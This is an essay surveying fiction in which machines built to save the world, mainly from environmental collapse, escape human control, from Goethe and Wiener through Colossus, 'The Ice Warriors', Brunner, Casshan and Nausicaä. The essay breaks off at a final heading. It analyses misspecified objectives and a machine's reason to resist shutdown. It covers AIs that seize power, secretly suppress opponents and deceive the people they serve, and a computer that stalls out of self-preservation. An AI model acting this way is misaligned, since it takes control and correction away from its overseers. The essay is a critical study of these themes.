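# Stories in which an AI built to solve the climate crisis escapes human control

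## What a rescue story is and where the plot comes from

Since the 1960s, novelists, television writers, comics artists and game designers have repeatedly told one story about artificial intelligence and the environment. The natural world is failing, so people build a machine to repair it or put an existing machine in charge, and the machine then does things its makers never wanted. Many of these works are climate fiction, meaning fiction in which climate change or environmental breakdown drives the plot. Writers used the same plot for nuclear war before they applied it to climate change, and storytellers used something close to it for magic long before computers existed.

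A rescue story is one in which people give a machine the task of ending a danger to the whole world and the machine escapes their control. A story about a robot that turns on its owners doesn't qualify if nobody asked the robot to end such a danger, and neither does a story about a machine that cleans up the planet and stops when told.

### An order to lower carbon dioxide

Suppose several governments build a very capable machine and give it a single order, to cut the carbon dioxide in the air as fast as possible from today's level of more than 420 parts per million to 280, about where it stood before the industrial age. That means removing more than a trillion tonnes of gas, and the total keeps growing as long as people burn fuel. The machine could build plants that filter carbon dioxide out of the air, but these take years and need enormous amounts of electricity. It can switch off every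 coal and gas power station in an afternoon, so it does that in January, and people in the north freeze. Trees take up carbon, and much of the land where they would grow well is planted with wheat, so the machine replaces the wheat with forest, and people starve. Because the dead no longer burn fuel, the carbon dioxide level falls slightly faster. The machine measures only that level, so by its measure the plan is working.

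Nothing has broken here, and the machine bears nobody any ill will. The governments wanted a climate that people could live in, and what they wrote down was a number. A machine's objective is whatever its makers build it or tell it to achieve, which may differ from what they want. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and not merely what they specified or rewarded. The carbon machine has a perfectly clear objective and is badly misaligned. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a similar example about an order to de-acidify the oceans.)

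Changing the order to "lower the carbon dioxide *and kill nobody*" would protect the people in the cold cities, but the machine could still sterilise everyone or ration food to just above the point of starvation. To close every such gap in advance, the governments would have to foresee every route that a better planner might find. The machine would also have a reason to stop them from switching it off, even if it didn't value survival or power for their own sake, because it can't remove carbon while it is off.

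A writer can also tell this story so that the machine hardly matters. In this version, the governments could have taxed coal, rebuilt their cities or asked rich people to fly less, but they bought a machine because all of that was hard. A writer who dislikes technofixes, which are technical remedies offered in place of political or social change, may think the disaster began with the purchase.

People can lose control of such a machine in three ways. Loss by seizure happens when the machine acts secretly or by force against the people in charge. For example, it might copy itself to computers that the governments can't reach and then close the power stations. Loss by dependence happens when people can no longer act or decide without the machine. The off switch still works, but after thirty years nobody else knows how to run the grid or the harvest, so nobody dares to use it. Loss by transfer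 happens when people knowingly hand power to the machine and cannot take it back. The governments might give up their veto so that no later government can go back to coal. A single story can use more than one of these, and most of the older ones do.

### The broom, the paw and the bottle factory

Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797) is about a boy who gives a reasonable order and then can't call it off. Alone in the sorcerer's house with a water barrel to fill, the lazy boy remembers part of a spell and sets a broom to fetching the water. The broom does the job promptly and well, but when the barrel overflows, the boy finds he has forgotten the words that stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, and then two brooms carry water. Only his master's return saves him from drowning.

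In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), the wish itself causes the trouble. A soldier back from India shows a family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners, and the father wishes for £200. A man from the factory where the son works then tells the parents that their son has died in an accident there. The company admits no responsibility but offers them £200. The parents wish their son back. Something knocks in the night, and the last wish sends it away.

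The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, treated both tales as practical advice for engineers. Wiener, known for his work on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, disputed the comfortable belief of the time that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put into it. After ten to twenty hours of practice, checkers programs could already beat the people who had written them. Wiener worried most about speed, because a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and then even sound criticism comes too late. His modern version of the broom is a bottle factory with a program for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere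 with a machine once it is running, we had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we want.

Wiener returned to the story of the monkey's paw four years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.* Magic, he wrote, "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Anyone who wants £200, but not as compensation for a son's death, has to say so. He expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine trained on war games, for example, would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory. People ordinarily pursue a goal in stages, checking as they go and turning back when something looks wrong. They lose that protection if the checking is built into a machine that nobody can inspect until the end. Wiener also put little trust in failsafes, devices that make a machine break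 down harmlessly, because an engineer can design one only against a danger that somebody has already recognised.

The book also contains an unkind portrait of the "gadget worshiper", who admires machines partly because they are fast and never answer back, and partly because he can blame them for dangerous decisions. Unlike the man in the warning about wishes, who makes a careless mistake, the gadget worshiper is getting something he wants.

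*Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI, points out how closely the 1960 article matches arguments made on the forum decades later. The arguments do match, but the broom and the paw in Wiener's examples don't make plans or mean well. A machine that is cleverer than its owners and devoted to their good appears instead in the science fiction of Wiener's day.

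### The machine as guardian

In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. He discovers a new shop full of sleek black robots, the humanoids, whose Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." The humanoids offer free trials, and within a day or so they are serving in the drugstore and helping the police. One of them brings Underhill a form that would sign over all his property in exchange for their service. When he refuses, it politely tells him that he has no choice. Later he drives through a red light, and the humanoid that stops him explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings. By the same reasoning, the humanoids forbid anything that carries a risk, watch everyone, prevent suicide, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy.

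Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. A discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his home planet, and in his grief he built machines to protect people from one another. He also made sure that no human could ever tamper with them, since anyone who could might turn them into weapons. That precaution was sensible, but it now prevents him from stopping them. He and Underhill aim a beam at the distant planet that houses the humanoids' central brain, but the attempt fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and remembers nothing. Underhill rides home with his hands folded, because there is nothing left for him to do. This is loss by transfer, because Sledge gave the humanoids power that he could not take back. They use force on anyone who objects, while everyone else gradually becomes dependent on them through free trials.

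Williamson plainly disapproved. The magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947) ran the story under the line "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!", which may have been the editor's wording, but Williamson was just as blunt. He told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that the theme in his notes was that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive. He wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb was on people's minds. He also traced its feeling to his first years on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother, afraid of scorpions and mountain lions, kept him too long in a crib. He came away with a lasting distrust of benevolent protection, including by people he "couldn't hate because I loved them". In an earlier conversation with Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*, he granted that the humanoids remove the threat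 of war, but said the result is "complete mental and physical stagnation".

Isaac Asimov took nearly the same premise and came out somewhere else. His robots obey three laws. They may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; they must obey orders that don't conflict with that; and they must protect themselves where neither of the other laws forbids it. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* sets these laws beside Williamson's directive and treats them as the same basic rules. (The humanoids' rule leaves out self-preservation, but a humanoid that let people destroy it could no longer guard anyone.)

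"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when four great computers, the Machines, manage the economies of Earth's four regions. People gave them the work because it had become too complicated for humans. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small errors, such as shortages and plants running below capacity. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a movement against the Machines, and wants to suppress it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. They have extended the first law, which protects individual human beings, to humanity as a whole. Humanity would suffer without the Machines, so they have been "quietly taking care of the only elements left that threaten them" (quoted in LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict*). Members of the Society lose money and influential posts but suffer nothing worse. The Machines hide what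 they are doing to avoid provoking resistance. The story combines dependence with a small degree of seizure, because people could not run the world economy without the Machines, and the Machines now secretly make sure that nobody tries.

It is harder to tell whether Asimov approves. Byerley is horrified that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of economic and social forces they didn't understand, and at least the Machines understand those forces and mean well. Asimov gives her the better of the argument, so the story is nearly utopian, and the rescue works. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* finds more anxiety in the story, over decisions made by machines so advanced that people can no longer follow how they work. Calvin's argument also has a hole, because the Machines harm people for opposing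 them, which an economic slump doesn't do.

Colossus starts out as a weapons system. D. F. Jones published the novel *Colossus* in 1966, and Joseph Sargent filmed it in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026) calls the adaptation faithful. The United States puts its nuclear arsenal under the control of a supercomputer in a bomb-proof bunker in the Rocky Mountains. The president says this removes emotion and flawed thinking from decisions that could end the world. The computer's designer, Charles Forbin, switches it on in a long, wordless opening scene. The web essay *Colossus: The Forbin Project* stresses that the handover is irrevocable. The makers' reasoning is much like Sledge's, in that they wanted a machine that no panicking human could override.

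Colossus soon announces that another system exists, a Soviet computer called Guardian that was built for the same purpose. The two governments warily let the machines connect, and the machines join forces and turn the missiles on the people they were supposed to defend. TCM's *The Forbin Project* reproduces the broadcast in which Colossus admits to killing thousands of people to save millions later, and gives the survivors a choice: "Obey me and live or disobey me and die." Colossus also promises to solve famine, over-population and disease. Its makers had given it only one danger to deal with, but once in charge it takes on the others unasked.

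Jones and Sargent don't want anyone to take the offer, and Forbin's reply is "NEVER!" Critics disagree about what went wrong. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the computer as arrogant and says it develops ambitions of its own. A review in Strange Horizons attributes the tyranny to the computer's assignment, since people start wars and a machine that has to guarantee peace must therefore control people. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when the lust for power is a product of evolution in one kind of primate. That is a good objection to an ambitious Colossus, but a much weaker one to a Colossus that is carrying out its orders. The film strongly supports the second reading in a speech that RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object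 is attained."

### Four questions for the environmental stories

Writers who moved this plot from war to the environment kept most of its parts but changed how much each one matters, so it helps to compare their stories on the same questions. The first is what people asked the machine to do, because an order to hit a number goes wrong differently from an order to keep a forest alive or to govern. The second is what power they gave it along with the task. A machine that can only advise needs somebody to act on its advice, but one with robots or missiles can act alone. The third is how people lost control: the machine seized it, they came to depend on the machine, they handed control over, or some mixture of these happened.

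The last question is whom or what the author blames, and readers of the same book are more likely to disagree about this than about the other questions. The author may blame the machine, the wording of the order, the person who gave it, or a whole society of what Wiener called gadget worshipers, who are glad to let a machine decide for them. A reader who thinks the wording was at fault will want more careful engineers, while one who faults the society may well think that careful engineers would only have made people more willing to buy the machine.

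## Computers asked to save the environment: The Ice Warriors (1967) and The Sheep Look Up (1972)

In two early stories about computers and environmental collapse, the computer never disobeys anyone or tries to take over, so the blame has to fall on the people or on the question they asked. In "The Ice Warriors", a six-part serial that the BBC broadcast in its science fiction series *Doctor Who* in November and December 1967, people hold back an ice age on a computer's advice, but it can't advise them when they need it most. In *The Sheep Look Up*, a 1972 novel by the British writer John Brunner, a man spends most of a year asking a computer how to save the world, and gets an answer. Strictly speaking, Brunner's novel isn't a rescue story, because nobody loses control of the computer.

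### The base that waits for instructions

Brian Hayles's serial is set in a far future in which glaciers threaten every major continent. The Doctor, a time traveller, arrives at Britannicus Base, an old country house under a plastic dome. Its leader, Clent, tells him how the ice age began, according to a fan transcript on TARDIS Guide. Civilisation had become very efficient under "the direction of the great World Computer", and a century ago it ended famine with artificial food. Since nobody needed farmland, people covered it with housing for a growing population and kept plants to a bare minimum. Carbon dioxide, which helps hold in the sun's heat, then became scarce, and one year there was no spring.

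Hayles had the chemistry backwards. Growing plants take carbon dioxide out of the air and clearing them puts it back, so a world that built over its fields would be more likely to overheat. But people still caused the disaster, which is why a commentator at Patheos finds the serial timely even though its climate is cooling. The cooling began as a side effect of one technological fix, artificial food, and people are now fighting it with another. Nobody asks Clent whether the World Computer recommended getting rid of the plants, and he never says.

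The second technofix is the ioniser, which concentrates the sun's heat on chosen areas. Too little heat lets the glaciers advance, while too much melts them and floods the land. At full power the ioniser can melt rock. Bases around the world have to coordinate their ionisers, so a failure at Britannicus endangers the whole plan. The base's computer helps to keep the ioniser stable and advises on everything else. Miss Garrett, the computer specialist, says proudly that the staff check every decision with it to eliminate the risk of failure. But the computer has no weapons and can't stop anyone from ignoring its advice.

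Clent never ignores the computer. When the Doctor glances at the dials and predicts an explosion in two minutes and 38 seconds, Clent calls this a bluff until the computer arrives at almost the same figure. He also has the computer assess the Doctor as a possible recruit ("High IQ but undisciplined for our needs"). One of Clent's scientists has dug a frozen Martian warrior out of the glacier and brought it back to the base. It comes to life and carries off Victoria, one of the Doctor's companions. The Doctor wants a search party. Clent offers to get an impartial opinion from the computer, which replies that the ioniser programme should continue and that a limited number of people will probably die.

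Clent has personal reasons for relying on the computer. He has never failed at a project, and he dreads having to report a failure to World Control. He picked his team himself, but Penley, the best ionisation expert in Europe, walked out in protest at the way he runs the base and now lives in an abandoned plant museum, stealing supplies. Clent tells the Doctor that he no longer trusts anyone, because human emotions are unreliable. He somewhat resembles Wiener's gadget worshiper, who liked machines partly because they could take the blame, although Clent is more frightened than lazy.

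The Martians' spaceship is buried in the glacier and has a reactor on board. If Clent turns the ioniser up to full power, the reactor may explode and contaminate the area for at least fifty years. If he doesn't, the ice will crush the base. An order arrives for every base to attack the glaciers together in six hours. Clent asks the computer what to do, and it tells him to set everything up and wait for more information.

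In the next scene, Clent explains to his staff what is wrong with this advice. He says the computer is too logical to gamble. Its function is to serve the community impartially, but it also aims to survive. Either an explosion or the glacier would destroy it, so anyone who demands a decision is "asking it to commit suicide", and it is stalling. Clent still tells everyone to do as the computer says.

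His explanation has a flaw, since waiting will destroy the computer too. Jamie, the Doctor's other companion, notices this towards the end, and the Doctor promises to explain another time. The most natural explanation is that the computer is forbidden to *choose* its own destruction but has no rule against letting it happen, so doing nothing always counts as safe. That would be a believable fault in its objective. If people tell a machine to avoid risky actions, it will do nothing when every action is risky, however dangerous that is. Unlike most self-preserving machines in science fiction, this one stalls instead of fighting for control.

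(There was a third option. Garrett points out that they still have time to evacuate, and Clent replies that he couldn't face world opinion. Leaving would have given Europe up to the ice, but it would have saved the people in the building.)

By the last episode the Doctor has been inside the spaceship and learned that its reactor is dangerous but won't necessarily explode. Penley, who has come back, says they must override the computer because, unlike people, it isn't designed to take risks. Clent says he can't, and Garrett says she doesn't dare. Clent insists on consulting the computer one last time, but when he tells it about the reactor, it spins round and babbles. Penley then turns the ioniser up to full. The glacier breaks up, and the ship burns with only a minor explosion. The synopsis on the fan site Doctor Who Guide presents this as proof that the risk was worth taking, but nobody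 in the control room knew the odds, and a large explosion would have made avoiding the risk look wise.

The Ice Warriors is a very pure case of losing control through dependence. The override works throughout the story, but only Penley, who had left the team, can bring himself to use it. Even he doesn't end the base's dependence on its machines. As soon as the danger is over, he tells Garrett to set all circuits to automatic and reconnect them to the world system.

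### Is it too simple?

In The A.V. Club's *Doctor Who (Classic): “The Ice Warriors”*, the reviewer reduces the conflict to one between people who say you shouldn't blindly trust computers and people who say you should, and doubts that it can fill six episodes. He also has little patience with Penley, who could have melted the glacier before resigning. Ross (2014), in *Doctor Who in an Exciting Adventure with the Information Society*, calls the serial a simplistic moral tale about a commander who must learn to trust his own intuition. But Clent, the commander, never learns this, because Penley makes the decision for him.

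Ross makes a more useful point about the period, though mainly in relation to two later serials. In the late 1960s, people imagining the future of computing generally pictured ever-larger central machines working for governments and didn't foresee a computer in every home. The World Computer fits that picture, which also helps explain why Hayles's characters treat the computer as an authority and why Garrett talks about it like a believer.

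Other reviewers are kinder. Television Heaven's *The Ice Warriors* finds the story's distrust of machines urgent rather than routine. A blog review, *‘The Ice Warriors’ (Patrick Troughton’s Doctor Who)* (2023), credits Hayles with avoiding the booming, power-hungry computer of so much science fiction. His computer behaves much as a real one would, and people have brought the folly on themselves. That seems right. The speeches for and against computers *are* crude, and there are far too many of them. But Clent understands why the advice is worthless and follows it anyway, which is a subtler failure than blind trust, and none of these reviewers gives Hayles much credit for it.

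### Thomas Grey's answer

*The Sheep Look Up* covers one year in the United States, with a chapter for each month from December to November. Brunner set it in the late 1970s, then the near future. People wear masks outdoors, and the tap water is nearly poisonous. The president, known as Prexy, responds to each disaster with a wisecrack. Austin Train, an ecologist whose warnings have inspired a protest movement he doesn't control, has gone into hiding.

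Thomas Grey, a minor character, is an actuary who calculates risks for an insurance company. Early in the book, he argues that the company should charge more for life insurance because pesticides and other poisons are shortening people's lives. The web essay *John Brunner* quotes his remark that it is "a short mental step" from the idea of killing plants or insects to the idea of killing animals and people. Grey later develops a detailed computer simulation of the world, hoping to find a way out of the crisis.

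Brunner withholds the result until the last few pages. In the meantime an epidemic infects tens of millions of Americans, pests destroy the crops, and a drug that the army had stored underground leaks into Denver's water and drives people there mad. The government imposes martial law. Train comes out of hiding and, at his televised trial, tells the country the truth about the poisoning before a bomb kills him. Grey then presents his findings on a television talk show, between emergency announcements. He says humanity can just about restore the balance of nature if we "exterminate the two hundred million most extravagant and wasteful of our species". In the final scene, a woman in Ireland smells smoke and wants to call the fire brigade, and a visiting doctor tells her that the smoke is blowing over from America.

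Grey's computer can only advise, and nobody sets out to follow its advice. Grey remarks that the country is, in a sense, already doing what his findings call for.

The reviewer in SFFWorld's *The Sheep Look Up* takes the massacre to be Brunner's own solution and strongly dislikes it, though he gives the number of people to be killed as 200,000, far fewer than in the novel. Goldman (1978), in *John Brunner's Dystopias*, doesn't go that far, but he finds hope in the ending. At his trial, Train says there is hope because starving refugees and upheaval at home are forcing the rich countries to bring back the armies that spread their way of life. Goldman reads this as a call to Americans to rebel and destroy their country, and he takes Grey's answer as confirmation. He thinks the burning of America is good for everyone else, and that the Americans have finally stopped behaving like sheep.

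The rest of the novel makes that hard to accept, and some of the best evidence against it is in Goldman's own article. He quotes Train saying in December that he doesn't mind the demonstrators among his followers, but fears that somebody will decide a whole city is offending against the biosphere and set off a nuclear bomb. Eleven months later, Grey's computer recommends the same thing on a larger scale, with calculations to support it. Grey also seems not to notice that he has taken the short mental step he warned his employers about. Brunner called the chapter's section "The Rational Proposal", which sounds much like "A Modest Proposal" (1729), Jonathan Swift's satirical pamphlet recommending that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Brunner may not have had Swift in mind, but a reader in 1972 could easily have noticed the resemblance.

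So the answer is at least partly a satire on the question. Grey wanted to know how to bring nature back into balance, and the calculation seems to have given little or no weight to deaths. The machine in the first section that starves people to lower carbon dioxide has the same defect, as does the machine that gives a similar answer in Debbie Urbanski's novel *After World* (2023).

But Brunner's choice of 200 million victims suggests that he wanted to do more than mock the question. *John Brunner* points out that this was roughly the population of the United States at the time, and finds the implication impossible to miss. The choice of victims also reverses a common argument of those years. Paul Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968), for example, opens with a crowded street in Delhi and worries above all about how many people there are, whereas Grey's computer ranks people by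 how much they consume. In the early 1970s Americans made up between 5 and 6 percent of the world's population and used about a third of its energy, so a plan to save the planet by killing people would require the fewest deaths if it targeted Americans.

The 200 million could instead live less wastefully, and Grey's answer makes sense only if nobody expects them to. Brunner gives little reason to expect it, since the novel shows Americans who would sooner buy a water filter than stop poisoning the water. That makes the indictment of rich consumers the most convincing of the three readings, with the satire on the question as the means of delivering it. Brunner's later remarks also fit this reading, because he would probably have mentioned a solution if he believed he had found one. Instead, in a 1994 article quoted in *John Brunner*, he advised anyone writing about the future to assume that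 governments will ignore long-term dangers in order to keep power, and that citizens will ignore them because thinking is too much like hard work.

### The Limits to Growth

A real computer model of the world became famous in March 1972, five months before Brunner's novel came out. *The Limits to Growth*, by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, described work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, businesspeople and officials. HiLobrow's *OMAC Your Enthusiasm (20)* (2026) explains that critics later named four of Brunner's novels the "Club of Rome quartet" after this group. The first two novels appeared in 1968 and 1969, before the report, so the name isn't evidence that Brunner borrowed from it. HiLobrow identifies Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* as a source for the fourth, *The Shockwave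 Rider*.

The MIT model, World3, is a set of equations that a computer works through in small steps from 1900 to 2100. Factories produce goods, and part of their output goes into building more factories, so industry tends to grow by a percentage each year. Population also grows by a percentage each year if births outnumber deaths. More people need more food, and farmers need land, along with fertiliser and machinery from industry, to grow it. Industry also uses up a fixed stock of resources such as metals and fuels. As the easy deposits run out, society has to use more of its capital to extract the rest, which leaves less to replace worn-out factories. Farms and factories give off pollution, which reduces harvests and shortens lives after a delay.

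The book uses chromium to show how much compounding growth matters. At the 1970 rate of use, the known reserves would have lasted 420 years. With use growing by 2.6 percent a year, they would last 95 years, or 154 years if the reserves turned out to be five times as large.

For the standard run, the team assumed that people would keep behaving much as they had since 1900 and that there were enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Industry, food and population all grow into the twenty-first century. Then extracting resources takes up so much capital that industry shrinks, and farming declines as a result. Population keeps rising for a few decades, then falls for lack of food and medical care. When the team doubled the resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

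Critics mainly objected that the team had built the collapse into the model. In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex argued that World3 let population, industry and pollution grow exponentially but didn't let technology do the same. In reality, when a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more of it, recycle it or use something else. The Sussex group reran the model with steady improvements of a percent or two a year in several areas, including finding resources and controlling pollution, and it no longer collapsed. The MIT team replied that the standard run was never a forecast, and that technology requires capital and takes time to spread. In their own runs with better technology, growth got past one limit and then hit another.

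The disagreement was about whether technology can keep improving fast enough forever, and neither side could settle that by running the model again. In 2008, the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that thirty years of real-world data followed the model's standard run fairly closely. In 2021, Gaya Herrington found a better match with two other runs, one with doubled resources and one with very rapid technical progress. These runs look much alike until about now and separate afterwards, so a good match so far is weak evidence about whether a collapse is coming.

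Grey and the MIT team both used a computer to look for a way out, and neither computer had any power to impose one. Grey and the team allowed different things to change. The MIT team tried a run in which births only replaced deaths from 1975 and new factories only replaced old ones from 1990, while people recycled more, polluted less and spent more of their income on food and services than on goods. The collapse disappeared, and average world income ended up at about half the American average in 1970. Similar policies no longer worked when the team delayed them until 2000.

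## Robots and planners that clean the Earth: Casshan (1973) and the Nausicaä manga (1982–1994)

Thomas Grey's computer recommended a massacre but could not carry it out. In *Casshan*, a Japanese cartoon series that began in October 1973, a robot reaches much the same conclusion and builds an army. In Hayao Miyazaki's manga (a Japanese comic) *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, which ran from 1982 to 1994, an artificial mind has a much better plan and is actually cleaning the Earth, but the heroine still destroys it.

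### The pollution removal robot

*Casshan* ran for 35 episodes. Professor Kotaro Azuma is building androids in a castle when lightning strikes and wakes one of them, BK-1. It escapes, renames itself Braiking Boss, builds more robots and makes war on humanity. Azuma's teenage son, Tetsuya, volunteers to become an android and fights back under the name Casshan.

Accounts differ on what BK-1 was for and why it turned on people. NKAC's *SHINZOUNINGENKYASHĀN*, an entry in an archive of Japanese broadcast scripts, calls it a "pollution removal robot" that becomes conscious, learns about human society and decides it must eliminate people because they are destroying the environment. SF Encyclopedia's *Casshan* mentions only androids "intended to help humanity", one of which wakes up and announces that he will conquer it. In The Fandom Post's *Casshan Complete Collection Blu-ray Anime Review* (2014),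 BK-1 wants to mix with people, but after one bad encounter it decides to exterminate or enslave them all.

The archive is probably right about the premise, since it files this synopsis with scripts by the series' main writer, Jinzo Toriumi. The blog post No Buzzkills' *Neo-Human Casshan* (2019) also describes an opening in which a catastrophe has damaged the forests and oceans, and Azuma builds the androids in response. The writers then seem to have mostly forgotten about it. In a typical episode, according to SF Encyclopedia, Braiking Boss attacks a city or seizes a resource so that he can make more robots, and sometimes he just vandalises things. It is hard to see what the forests get out of this. The rejected creature probably comes from *Frankenstein*, which Animetudes' *The History of Tatsunoko* (2022) names as one of the show's main influences. (A 1993 remake kept the environmental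 premise. Its robots, as Fandom's *Casshan* puts it, were designed to help civilisation avert an ecological disaster.)

Azuma gave BK-1 the job of removing pollution. BK-1 reasons that people produce the pollution, so the thorough way to do the job is to remove the people. If the objective covers only pollution, this reasoning contains no mistake, and the machine that starved people to lower carbon dioxide reasoned in the same way. But then the lightning that gave BK-1 a mind is hardly needed, because any robot with this objective that was clever enough to find out where pollution comes from could have reached the same conclusion with its circuits in perfect order.

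The series attributes BK-1's malfunction to lightning. In the last episode, Azuma uses material from Halley's Comet to make a ray that destroys robots, Casshan kills Braiking Boss, and from then on robots work happily for the human race. The ending implies that BK-1 was one faulty machine and that people can go back to building good ones.

### Polluters and victims

The Japanese public had heard for years that people were poisoning the environment, but the accusations usually named specific polluters. The journalist Atsuko Masano writes in *Has Japan Learned the Lessons of Past Pollution Crises?* that four diseases caused by industrial pollution helped give rise to the country's environmental activism. The best known is Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning that people got by eating fish from a bay where the chemical company Chisso had released mercury. Officials first recorded the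 disease in 1956, but the chronology in *Minamata Disease The History and Measures*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, shows that no court ordered Chisso to pay victims until 1973.

On 5 October 1973, three days after the first episode of *Casshan* aired, Japan enacted a law to compensate people made ill by pollution. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Compensation for Pollution-related Health Damage* (1973) gives each recognised patient a "pollution medical notebook", pays for costs ranging from medicine to funerals, and charges polluting businesses for part of the total.

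The Minamata case shows what is wrong with BK-1's reasoning as a moral argument, though the dates don't prove that Toriumi was thinking of it. The patients had fought for years to establish that a particular company had poisoned them. Grey's computer at least chose its victims by how much they consumed, but BK-1 blames human beings in general, so it would kill Chisso's directors and the families who ate the fish for the same offence.

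### A forest that cleans the ground

Miyazaki named Minamata as an inspiration for *Nausicaä*. A thousand years before the story begins, industrial civilisation destroyed itself in a war called the Seven Days of Fire. A forest of giant fungi, the Sea of Corruption, has since spread over most of the land. Its air is deadly, and it is defended by enormous insects, the largest of which are the Ohmu. The survivors live around its edges, fight over what is left and think of the forest as a curse.

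Nausicaä, the princess of a small valley, is fond of the forest and studies it. She secretly grows some of its plants in clean soil and water and finds that they give off no poison, so the poison must come from the ground. Later she falls through the forest floor into a cavern where the air is clean. Given enough time, the forest will clean the whole planet, because its trees draw pollution out of the soil, lock it in their tissue, turn to stone and eventually crumble into harmless sand.

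Miyazaki's film version, released in March 1984, ends at roughly this stage of her understanding. He had written only 16 of the manga's 59 chapters by then. In Yom's interview *Now, after Nausicaa has finished* (1994, available in a fan translation), he said he had decided to take the film only as far as her discovery of the forest's purpose. Viewers could easily conclude that nature was repairing what people had broken. SF Encyclopedia's *Kaze no Tani no Nausicaa* accordingly connects the story to Gaia theory, the idea that living things together keep the Earth fit for life. Miyazaki complained to Yom that some people read the manga with the film in mind, took Nausicaä for a "warrior for environmentalism" and never got beyond that.

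He spent the next ten years making that view of her harder to hold. Two empires, Torumekia and the Doroks, go to war, and Nausicaä has to lead her valley's soldiers on the Torumekian side. The Doroks breed a mould from the forest as a weapon, lose control of it and turn most of their own country into more forest. Nausicaä also becomes responsible for a God Warrior, one of the giant living weapons that burned the old world, because it wakes up and takes her for its mother. (Miyazaki had put a sleeping God Warrior into the story years earlier because he was stuck and wanted something huge. He had no overall plot, and said that he often understood what he had written only much later.)

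Nausicaä sets out with the God Warrior for Shuwa, the Doroks' holy city, to put an end to the source of their weapons. On the way she finds a hidden garden where an artificial caretaker preserves crops, animals and music from before the war. There she works out that people made the forest, because an ecosystem that cleans up after humans and then disappears seems planned. Its designers also altered humans to tolerate the pollution, so nobody now living could survive in the clean world the forest is creating.

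### The Crypt's offer

The weapons come from the Crypt, a vast black building made of living tissue. Scientists built it near the end of the industrial age, and the artificial mind inside speaks for them. It gives fragments of ancient knowledge to the rulers who protect it. The All The Tropes wiki entry *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind (manga)* describes this as a way of keeping its plan on schedule. The Dorok emperors have used this knowledge to prolong their lives (Anime News Network, 2011) and to make deadlier weapons.

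When Nausicaä confronts it, the mind defends its makers well. It asks her to imagine billions of people willing to do anything to survive poisonous air, barren soil and one new disease after another. Every religion and every interest had its own idea of justice, it says, and people had even built a god to settle their disputes. This apparently refers to the God Warriors, who ended the disputes by burning everything. In its account, there was no time left to persuade anyone, so the scientists made a forest to clean the Earth, changed people enough to live beside it, and left the rest to the future.

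The plan has worked for a thousand years. The Crypt also contains the eggs of a new humanity and the knowledge needed to change present humans back so that they can live in clean air. The mind doesn't ask to rule forever. It promises that the replacement will be gradual, that humans will become a gentle species, and that music and poetry will matter most to them once science and technology have served their purpose.

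The war outside is the best evidence in its favour. After a thousand years in the ruins of one catastrophe, people have bred an uncontrollable mould and dug up a God Warrior. If unchanged humans inherit a clean planet, they may well poison it again, so a designer who cared about the planet and its people would have good reason to make the next humans less violent.

### Why Nausicaä refuses

Nausicaä doesn't doubt that the Crypt's makers acted from idealism in a desperate time, but she accuses the mind of hiding the truth from the people whose lives it arranged. It let them hope for a clean world without telling them that this world was intended for others. It also kept giving dangerous knowledge to emperors, so it is partly responsible for some of the violence that seems to justify its plan.

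Her second objection is that the Crypt cannot change. The Ohmu, the mould, the forest and human beings all keep turning into something their designers never planned, while the Crypt only follows its schedule. She also rejects the schedule's premise that a designer can separate the pure part of life from the corrupt part and keep only the pure. When the mind calls her a darkness and says that life is light, she answers that life is a light that shines *in* the darkness. She argues that suffering and foolishness are part of being human and won't disappear just because the air is clean.

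Nausicaä orders the God Warrior to destroy the Crypt, and it does so and dies. The eggs die too, and the means of adapting people to clean air is lost. She is horrified at what she has done. She tells the dying king of Torumekia that the eggs would have become gentle, wise people, unlike themselves, and he replies that such creatures could not be called human. Then she goes outside and tells the crowd that they must live.

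Nausicaä doesn't tell people that they could never live in the pure land they believe is waiting for them. In *The Finale of Nausicaa*, the critic Yoko Gomi points out that she is prepared to keep up this lie. The forest will go on cleaning whether or not the Crypt exists. If people don't adapt, their descendants will have to choose between a shrinking area of poisoned land and clean land that kills them.

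### Life against planning, or a clean world refused

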